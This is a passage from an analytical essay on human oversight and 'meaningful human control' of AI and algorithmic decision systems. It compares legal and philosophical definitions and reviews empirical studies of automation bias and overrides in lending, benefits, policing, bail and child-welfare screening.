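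The boundary between oversight and control is less firm than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line where a human inspector at the end rejects faulty products. If the system is the production line alone, the inspector examines its finished output, which is oversight. If the system includes the inspector, she stops faulty products from leaving the system, which is control. They accept that management decides where the system's boundary lies. They also recognise a form of "active oversight" in which someone monitors a system in real time and intervenes, which is hard to reconcile with placing oversight after the event or at the level of governance.

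The caseworker who confirms refusals resembles the inspector, so the distinction does not settle which label applies to him. Manheim and Homewood are more helpful on what either label requires. Someone must be able to detect failures, and the organisation must explain which risk each measure addresses and why the measure is enough, which it does not do by saying only that there is a human in the loop.

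### Counting the questions a machine asks

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) takes its definitions from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can calculate. The theory includes the oracle machine, an imaginary program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. How the source finds its answers doesn't matter. The paper treats the AI system as the program and the human as the source.

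They then count the questions that make a difference. A question is "real" only if different answers would leave different sets of possible outputs. Asking a person to continue or stop is not a real question, because stopping produces no output. This gives them three set-ups, which they illustrate with a route planner:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. The planner offers the driver one route to take or leave. Mathematically, the program is a "total function", whose result depends on the input alone.
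- **Endpoint action:** the machine asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the output. The planner offers several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a "many-one reduction".
- **Involved interaction:** the machine asks several real questions, with no limit fixed in advance, and each answer can affect what it asks next. The driver says she wants to visit her sibling, the planner asks when and with whom, and it may end up suggesting the train. This corresponds to a "Turing reduction".

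Chiodo and colleagues read Article 22 GDPR as generally prohibiting trivial monitoring for significant decisions. In their view, regulators currently accept endpoint action, but they would prefer involved interaction. With this approach, the person learns something about what the program is doing from each question, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. The person may then notice early that the program is using something it should ignore.

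Chiodo and colleagues also describe a trade-off between explainability and responsibility, which they call unavoidable. When a person makes one choice at the end, it is easy to see what she contributed but hard to see how the machine arrived at the options. When she answers fifteen questions along the way, the process is easier to follow, but even a complete log may not show which answer led to a bad result, because each one influenced the later questions. Their definitions are formal, but they support this claim with an informal argument, not a proof. An engineer could recover some of the lost information by rerunning the program with one answer changed, though nobody could be sure how the person would have answered the questions that followed.

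The mathematics also leaves out human limits, as the paper acknowledges. In this theory, answering twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance is nearly equivalent to choosing once from a list of 1,048,576 options, although only the questions would be practical for a driver.

A more serious difficulty is that a definition based on the answers people could give cannot distinguish a careful bank from one that always follows a credit score. Chiodo and colleagues say that in the SCHUFA case the bank moved from endpoint action into trivial monitoring because it simply applied the score. But by their own definition the bank still faced a real question, since a different answer would have changed the outcome. The design had stayed the same, and only the bank's behaviour made it look automatic.

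### "Meaningful human control" in the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* credits the British organisation Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of that debate. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases where a person is present but contributes nothing, such as a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

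The phrase "meaningful human control" quickly became popular with governments, but Crootof (2016) explains in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* that its popularity is little evidence that they agree on what it means. One state might take it to mean that a person approves each action of a weapon, another that an operator can veto the weapon's actions, and another that people wrote the program. All of them could sign the same declaration, although the last reading would permit a weapon that nobody supervises.

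Several organisations tried to define human control more specifically. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which opposes autonomous weapons, demanded that a commander have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of aborting the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, asked for informed decisions, enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. Crootof finds such lists useful, but expects states to keep arguing about what counts as enough information or proper training.

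The stricter list would also rule out weapons nobody considers autonomous. As the think tank's analysts remarked, people have used weapons without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and a catapult's operator can't stop the stone after launching it. Crootof also worries that insisting on control could lead to more deaths. A precision-guided missile may kill fewer civilians than a bomber with a crew, even though the crew has more control over the attack. She therefore proposes that no interpretation of meaningful human control may weaken the existing duties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions.

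Beyond that minimum, Crootof defends the vagueness because states often agree on a principle before they agree on what it requires. They recognized a right to life, for example, while disagreeing about capital punishment. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", which settles the extreme cases but leaves others, such as landmines that deactivate themselves, open to argument.

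Others think the meaning of "human control" can be drawn from existing arguments and law. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) derive it from the main arguments against autonomous weapons, which are that such weapons could not comply with humanitarian law, would leave nobody accountable and would violate human dignity. Human Rights Watch (2016) points to legal models, including disarmament treaties that prohibit weapons lacking human control and rules that make control a condition of liability.

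These replies show that a vague term can still be coherent, since courts apply words like "reasonable" every day. But Crootof's defence suits treaties better than laws on automated decisions about individuals. States can develop the meaning of a treaty over decades, whereas a welfare agency has to decide now how its caseworkers will review claims. Until a court rules otherwise, the agency can choose the interpretation of the law that costs least.

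The weapons debate has not produced a treaty either. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before the conference. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

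A sharper definition alone would probably not have changed this result, since the dispute was largely about whether to have binding rules at all. But the definition is also unsettled. The European Society of International Law's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required* notes that states speak of "meaningful" control, "sufficient" control and "appropriate" levels of human judgement, and mean different things by these terms.

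### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical definition. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Agoraphobia, for example, can keep someone from acting on a strong reason she recognises, such as an injured neighbour outside who needs help. The paper extends this theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

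They call one condition tracking. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that the system would have acted differently if those had been different. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It performed well, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Software that detects benefit fraud could fail in the same way, for example by treating irregular income as a sign of dishonesty, even if it was right most of the time.

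The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The condition is not met if, for example, the programmers of a weapon know its weaknesses but think that responsibility lies with the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

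Neither condition requires an operator to be present when the system acts. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* distinguishes meaningful human control, which depends mainly on whether the machine's behaviour changes with people's reasons, from control in engineering, which depends on a causal link between controller and machine. If a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, separate lanes could therefore help to keep it under meaningful human control.

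One objection is that the definition does not specify whose reasons matter. They could be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's, and they could be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. In their view, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful human control over an unlawful attack. They treat control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. This is reasonable, but it limits how far the concept can protect a benefit claimant. Software that faithfully carries out a minister's wish to refuse as many claims as possible could satisfy both conditions.

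Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a different problem, which is that reasons do not always favour one option. If two job applicants have strengths that nobody can rank, it is unclear what a hiring system would have to do to track the relevant reasons. One could reply that the system should pass such cases to a person, but it would first have to recognise them. Kozlovski also asks whether "understanding" a system, as tracing requires, means knowing how it usually behaves or knowing its inner logic. The framework is deliberately open on this point so that it can fit different fields, but a regulator would have to choose.

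### Can people correct a machine that is better than they are?

All four accounts leave room for someone to intervene, and an intervention is only useful if that person can tell when the system is wrong. The incoherence argument starts from this requirement and the fact that an organisation uses a system because it is faster or more accurate than its staff. Staff who could reliably spot the system's errors could have made the decisions themselves, while the corrections of staff who can't will make things worse. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that a complete human assessment would take a long time, which is why people use AI to help them.

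Wilson and colleagues report that Vaccaro and co-authors reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. If this holds generally, overseers have less to add as AI systems improve.

But a person can improve a system's results without being more accurate than the system overall. Suppose a system decides 95 of 100 loan applications correctly, and a loan officer working alone would get 85 right. She overrides four of the system's decisions, correcting three errors and introducing one, which brings the number of correct decisions to 97. If every decision is yes or no and all errors are equally serious, her overrides help whenever more than half of them are right. The incoherence argument therefore needs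 a stronger premise, that she cannot tell which decisions to override.

An officer can sometimes spot an error in a task she couldn't do herself, because checking an answer may be easier than finding it. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish recognising an error from being able to do the whole task, and note that common designs ask people to correct an output when letting them abort the task would be less demanding. An officer can easily see that the software has used the tax record of someone with the same name. But this works only if she has something to check the output against. When the bank decides on a loan, it has nothing to compare a 9 per cent probability of default with, and if it refuses the loan, it will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

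She may also know something that isn't in the system's data, for instance that the applicant starts a permanent job next month. A system that is more accurate on average can still be wrong when its data lack the decisive fact. This advantage depends on her forming her own view. Baum and Laux warn that people who work with a system for a long time may come to interpret situations through it. In their example, a doctor who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care has learned to assess danger the way the system does, so she is a less independent check on it even though she can still override it.

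People can also control a system by setting limits, which does not require them to be better at its task. A legislature can forbid lenders to use postcodes, and a bank's management can require that a person decide every application above €20,000, even if neither can predict defaults. A system is also "better" only at a goal that people have chosen. Whether a bank should lend to people with little credit history is partly a question about fairness and risk, which greater accuracy does not answer. Manheim and Homewood caution that limits work only for situations that somebody has foreseen, and may fail when circumstances change. Baum and Laux nevertheless expect limits set in advance to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow.

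The incoherence argument is strong against a common arrangement in which a person has to redo the system's judgement with the same information and less time. Many caseworkers are in roughly this position. The argument suggests that people will often need methods other than reviewing outputs one by one to control systems that outperform them, but it does not show that they cannot control such systems.

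### Whose control?

The people who set an AI system's limits are usually not the people who monitor it. In lending, the "human" in "human control" could be the loan officer who uses the software, the bank that deploys it, the company that provides it or the state that regulates it. More control for one of them can mean less for another. For example, if the provider can change the model after selling it, the bank cannot fully determine how its loan decisions are made.

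The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a sharp example of this conflict. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) says the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation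 for the company's speech.

This dispute was over whether a provider may limit what a state does with its model. A rule that humans must control AI would not have resolved it, because there were humans on both sides.

### One loan, four verdicts

Suppose a bank uses software that estimates each loan applicant's risk of default and recommends refusal if it is above 8 per cent. A loan officer must confirm every decision. She can change it, but she sees only the risk score, and she has changed 3 of the last 1,000 decisions. The software treats irregular deposits as a warning sign, so it overestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people with good incomes. The provider's engineers know about this flaw but assume that the bank will correct for it. The bank's managers, who accept responsibility for the decisions, don't know about it.

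Another bank has no loan officer. One of its managers understands the software well and had the provider correct the flaw before the bank began using it. She decided which loan applications the software may handle, reviews the results every month, can suspend it, and accepts that she is accountable for what it does.

| Account | Officer confirms each decision | No officer, but an informed manager |
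|---|---|---|
| Baum and Laux | The officer is in the loop but is not an overseer | Nobody is in the loop; the manager is on it and may qualify as an overseer |
| Manheim and Homewood | Control or oversight, depending on whether the officer is part of the system; weak in either case, because she cannot detect errors | Control through the limits, oversight through the monthly review |
| Chiodo and colleagues | Endpoint action by design, trivial monitoring in practice | Trivial monitoring at most |
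| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No meaningful human control, because tracking and tracing both fail | Meaningful human control is possible |

The accounts agree, for different reasons, that the officer adds little, but they disagree about the manager. Chiodo and colleagues would place her bank at the bottom of their scale because she contributes nothing to individual decisions. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, that does not matter if the software responds to the right reasons and she understands it and is responsible for it. The disagreement is partly about what control is for. An applicant with an unusual history needs someone who can change the decision in her case, and a monthly review comes too late for that. If the software consistently underrates a group of applicants, they need someone who can see the pattern and change the software.

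Article 22 GDPR is closer to Chiodo and colleagues' position on this point. It clearly applies to the bank without a loan officer. An applicant at the other bank must first show that the officer's confirmation was a formality to get its protection.

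## How often do people catch and correct an AI system's errors?

People overlook many of an AI system's errors and also overturn many of its correct outputs. An overseer who does both can cause more wrong decisions than the system would have made alone. Results vary widely between studies. Most bail judges in one American city did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, while child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania often went against risk scores that a software fault had distorted. The difference seems to depend partly on what other information the overseers had and how well they used it.

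### Why monitoring is hard

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her point, people become supervisors when machines take over routine work, and they lose the experience they need to step in when the machine fails. A caseworker who has assessed benefit claims for ten years knows what a suspicious payslip looks like. If he then spends five years confirming the software's recommendations, he gets little practice at spotting the errors he is there to catch, and a colleague who joined after the software arrived has never had any.

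Evidence that AI is causing such a loss of skill is still thin. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that the tasks most exposed to AI are the expert, judgement-heavy ones that oversight depends on, but it does not measure lost skill. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, one of whom said her coding skills were "getting rusty", which is suggestive at best.

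A separate problem is that people may stop paying attention. Another of the 12 checked an AI system's work closely at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing well. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means people check least when a system has a good record, and such a system can still make errors. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the accuracy-trust paradox, in which more capable systems are harder to supervise.

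A caseworker who reads one file at a time is less likely to lose concentration than someone watching a radar screen, but can still be prone to automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on automation bias to language models that use security software, distinguishes two kinds of error. People commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as a recommendation to refuse a valid claim. They commit errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The World Economic Forum cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55 per cent of the time, even though they could have checked the information that would have exposed the fault.

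The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they viewed AI favourably. Many office systems are likely to add such work unintentionally, for instance by letting staff accept a recommendation with one click but asking for a written justification if they reject it.

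Following the machine can also be safer for the person who decides. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges faced less blame if a released defendant committed a crime, because they could point to the recommendation. If that is right, judges may follow advice they do not particularly believe, and training them to be aware of automation bias would not change that.

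People also distrust machines too much. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. This is how alert fatigue develops. If software marks 100 files as doubtful and 95 turn out to be fine, a caseworker soon learns to dismiss every warning, including the five that are correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When AI advice contradicted their first answer, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The experiment covered only errors of commission, so it does not show how often people miss what a system fails to flag.

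### When overrides do more harm than good

The effect of human oversight therefore depends on both the share of wrong outputs an overseer catches and the share of correct ones he overturns. Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 benefit claims, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. A caseworker reviews them all and catches 60 per cent of the errors, which saves 30 people from a wrongful refusal but leaves 20 wrongly refused. He also overturns 10 per cent of the 950 correct refusals, which creates 95 new errors because the agency now pays people who are not entitled to benefits. Although he caught most of the software's errors, his review raised the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 115.

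As with the loan officer's overrides, his help only if more than half of them are right. In terms of rates, that means:

catch rate × error rate > false-override rate × (1 − error rate)

With a catch rate of 60 per cent and an error rate of 5 per cent, the left side is 0.03. The false-override rate must then be below 0.03 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2 per cent. Rearranging the condition shows how well he has to discriminate. He must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one, because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. The better the system, the stricter the requirement:

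| Share of outputs that are wrong | Highest tolerable false-override rate, if the overseer catches 60% of errors | How many times likelier he must be to override a wrong output than a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 4 |
| 5% | 3.2% | 19 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 99 |

The condition becomes easier to meet only when caseworkers have something that helps them tell errors from correct outputs, such as a document the software did not use. A manager cannot achieve this by telling them to be more suspicious, because they would probably catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs.

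The calculation so far treats all errors as equally bad, which few people would accept for benefits. If a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the 50 wrongful refusals made without the caseworker count as 250 units of harm. With him, 20 wrongful refusals and 95 wrongful payments count as 195, so his review reduces total harm even though it adds errors. It does so whenever a wrongful refusal is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a wrongful payment. In general, each side of the condition has to be multiplied by the harm done by each error it counts.

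Under the same weights, oversight can also look much worse. If the software recommends paying 1,000 claims and the caseworker performs as before, he stops 30 wrongful payments but wrongly refuses 95 people. His review raises the harm from 50 units to 495. A legislature that cares most about wrongful refusals therefore has good reason to require human review of refusals and let approvals be automatic. But no formula can determine the weights, and an agency under pressure to save money may choose different ones than its claimants would.

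### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers stop an AI system from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the three-step experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the first step, they recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay.

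The researchers then used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. Two "generic" models, one for hiring and one for lending, included gender and nationality among their inputs, and both strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Two "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Finally, in the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries chose whom to hire or lend to. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third with advice from a fair model and a third with advice from a generic one. The screen showed both applicants' characteristics, the AI's grade for each characteristic, and an overall grade. The researchers told the participants with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed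 well.

Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI.

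The advice nevertheless changed who got the job or the loan. Participants who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. So an overseer can ignore much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because small effects in the same direction add up over many decisions.

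Participants who had said they preferred a certain kind of applicant tended to choose that kind. Their preferences influenced choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so the preferences persisted alongside the advice without becoming stronger. Gaudeul and colleagues go further than these data support and conclude that participants relied on AI selectively, when it supported what they already believed, as other studies they cite have found. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports, however, that when Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files in 2019, adding a risk score widened the racial disparity in their decisions in some conditions.

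The experiment is limited because adding up numbers for five minutes is unlike a real job and participants earned only a few euros. But it bears on Article 14 of the AI Act, which calls for overseers to understand a system's limitations. These professionals worked in the relevant fields, and the researchers had told them what was wrong with the generic AI and shown them how heavily it weighted gender. This information was not enough for them to correct the advice, which would have required subtracting the effect of gender and nationality from each overall grade, twelve times over. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of them, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They also said they rarely learn whether a decision made with AI was right, and that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

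### Do explanations, feedback and practice help?

People who supervise badly at first might learn to do it better. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) tested this with 1,565 people online. In each of 16 rounds, participants saw an image with about 900 to 3,100 dots, too many to count in the 60 seconds they had. They guessed the number, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their guess. For most participants, the algorithm's estimates were much too low because it counted dots in three small areas near the edges of the image and scaled up the average, although the dots were denser in the middle.

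Participants fell into groups that differed in what help they got:

- An explanation of how the algorithm worked, including a picture of the areas it sampled, made people follow it less. Their guesses did not improve, and may have become worse.
- Feedback, in the form of the true number after each round, also made people follow the algorithm less, and their guesses did improve.
- People who received both did no better than those who received neither.

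The explanation seems to have helped people see that the estimate was wrong without giving them a better one. Overseers are often in this position. For example, a caseworker who learns that the software handles irregular income badly may distrust a score of 82 without knowing what the right score is.

An earlier opinion piece on this research, published in The Parliament Magazine while the AI Act was still a proposal, was more pessimistic. It reported that people do not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. The 2022 version of the paper, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, said that participants could not verify the algorithm's quality. Biermann and colleagues now put little weight on that finding because it depends heavily on the task. They also added a group of 302 people who received both kinds of help and saw images on which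 the algorithm alternately did well and badly. This group followed the algorithm more closely when it did well. People can therefore learn when to trust a system, but practice without feedback did not teach them.

Many overseers lack feedback. If a caseworker wrongly refuses someone benefits and she doesn't appeal, he never learns of his mistake. Biermann and colleagues point out that the Commission's proposed Article 14 covered training and explanation but didn't mention feedback, and the final text doesn't require it either. However, the experiment may overstate how much feedback would help in an office, because participants could use the last true answer as a starting point for their next guess, while a caseworker can't decide a claim by looking up the previous one.

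Explanations have had disappointing results elsewhere too. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the task alone. The paper also reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Research with current AI agents is only beginning. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to build six small programs with an AI coding agent. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read, test or change it, or ask questions. They could submit their work only after it passed automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functions. In two of the six tasks, the researchers had planted a defect that the checks did not detect.

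Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Beginner programmers fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no difference. On this evidence, an organisation that appoints its most enthusiastic AI users as overseers would be using the wrong criterion.

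Participants fixed 28 per cent of the defects in the first three tasks. After seeing how their first solutions had performed, they fixed 51 per cent in the last three. This improvement fits the dot experiment, although practice may explain part of it.

Participants did not stay alert for long. In other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These are small numbers from few people, but the drop is worrying. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, whereas someone overseeing a good system may see dozens of correct outputs between errors. If one correct output is enough to make people relax, catch rates in the laboratory will overstate those in real work.

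### People and AI against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in a benefits office.

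Wilson and colleagues cite the finding that people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall averaged 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did worse by 0.54 where the AI was better alone, but did better by 0.46 where people were better alone. Compared with people alone, the combination did better by 0.64.

One set of experiments in the review shows the split with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was equally accurate on both tasks:

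| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

People introduced more errors than they removed when working with an AI on hotel reviews, but removed nearly two thirds of the AI's errors when the task involved birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves or the AI. They found no significant effect from showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence in its answer.

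Whether a human and an AI together beat the better of the two alone matters if an organisation is free to choose between these options, but legislators may rule out using the AI alone for reasons other than accuracy. The experiments also predate the current models, and their results vary greatly. Still, the pattern is consistent with the fact that overrides improve accuracy only when they correct more errors than they introduce.

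### Police in Spain and judges in the United States

Spanish police officers have much more at stake than laboratory participants when they decide whether to accept an algorithm's rating. When a woman reports violence by a partner, an officer enters the answers to 35 yes-or-no questions into VioGén, which rates the risk that the man will attack her again. The rating affects how much protection she gets. The New York Times' *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024) reported that police are trained to overrule the rating if the evidence calls for it, but keep it about 95 per cent of the time. In January 2022, VioGén rated the risk to Lobna Hemid as low. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection, and seven weeks later her husband killed her.

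As with the credit scores in the SCHUFA case, such a rate does not by itself prove rubber-stamping, and it does not show whether an officer's changes help. For example, three officers might each review 1,000 ratings, of which 50 are wrong. The first changes the 50 wrong ones and leaves no errors. The second changes 50 at random, which on average corrects two or three and makes the rest wrong, leaving about 95 errors. The third changes none and leaves 50. The first two have the same override rate, but the second does worse than the officer who never intervenes. To tell careful officers from careless ones, someone has to know which ratings were wrong, for instance by planting errors among them.

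Spain has not published that information. The New York Times reported that the government had released no comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit. The newspaper found the ratings of 98 women later killed by partners or former partners, and 55 of them had been rated at negligible or low risk. However, 83 per cent of the women in active cases had one of those ratings, so if the ratings were unrelated to homicide, roughly 81 of the 98 would have been rated that low. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods. The Interior Ministry says that some of the killings happened more than a year after the assessment or involved a different partner, and that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to about 15 per cent of cases since 2007.

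The officers' working conditions are a better reason to doubt their review. In some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims, according to a police union. Officers also lack an independent view of the case, because VioGén calculates the rating from the answers they enter. If a frightened woman leaves out the worst of what happened, the officer and the software both misjudge the risk. Hemid was tired and wanted to get home, and her neighbours told the newspaper that nobody had interviewed them.

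The 95 per cent figure predates Spain's changes to the system. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) says that a new version, VioGén-2, has been in place since October 2024 and that a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025. According to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*, the new model removes the lowest rating, "no risk appreciated", and revises the algorithms. The Comunidad de Madrid, the regional government, has still demanded a review of how VioGén-2 assesses risk, because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating.

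*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city and found that they often override an algorithm's recommendations, and that most of them do it badly. The algorithm scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. By law, the judges may consider only that same risk when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial.

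It is hard to measure how well judges predict misconduct, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date if released. The economists used the fact that the city assigns cases to judges almost at random. Among defendants with similar scores, some judges release more people than others do, so the outcomes under lenient judges suggest how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. The economists could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Using the same rate matters because a judge who is simply stricter will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it.

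When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

The successful judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. They overrode it about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

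Article 26 of the AI Act calls for roughly this kind of overseer, an experienced official with extra information, legal authority and the confidence to disagree. Most of these judges had all of that, and it made their decisions worse. The good judges did not differ from the rest in years of experience or political affiliation, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A court that wanted to give discretion only to judges who use it well would have to measure their results.

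### Call workers who went against wrong scores

The best evidence that people can correct a system on the job comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, software has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records with public services. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

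For more than a year, a fault fed wrong values into the calculation. In some cases the software recorded no history with the authorities for families that had one. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The fault made this comparison possible, since no ethics board would have allowed researchers to give workers wrong scores in cases involving real children.

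When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator in nearly 60 per cent of cases where the correct score was higher and in about 30 per cent of the others. They were usually right to investigate the underestimated cases. After the visits, the county opened a case for more than half of these families, against 15 per cent of the rest. Workers also resisted scores that were too high, though less strongly. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those wrongly given that label.

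That last figure means that a wrong label still led to an investigation more than half the time. Below the highest scores, workers reacted little when the software overstated the risk. Many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The figures are not equivalent to the catch rates and false-override rates in the benefit example, because even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. A worker who closes a case with a correct score of 19 may have heard something on the phone that justifies closing it.

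De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the workers' situation enabled them to correct the software's errors. They had heard the call, which the software did not take into account. They could open the family's records, which still contained the correct values, and had time to read them. They had made these decisions for years before the software arrived, so they knew how to interpret the records without a score. They could also depart from the score, although the most serious cases required a supervisor's consent.

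The call workers may never have noticed that the software was faulty. Someone who forms her own view from the call and the records will disagree with a bad score more often than with a good one, whether or not she suspects an error. The workers were still doing their original task, with the score as one more piece of information, rather than monitoring the software. The participants in the dot experiment had no comparable information to use when they distrusted the estimate, and the Spanish officers had mostly the answers they had typed in themselves. Extra information is not always enough, though, since the bail judges had it and most used it poorly.

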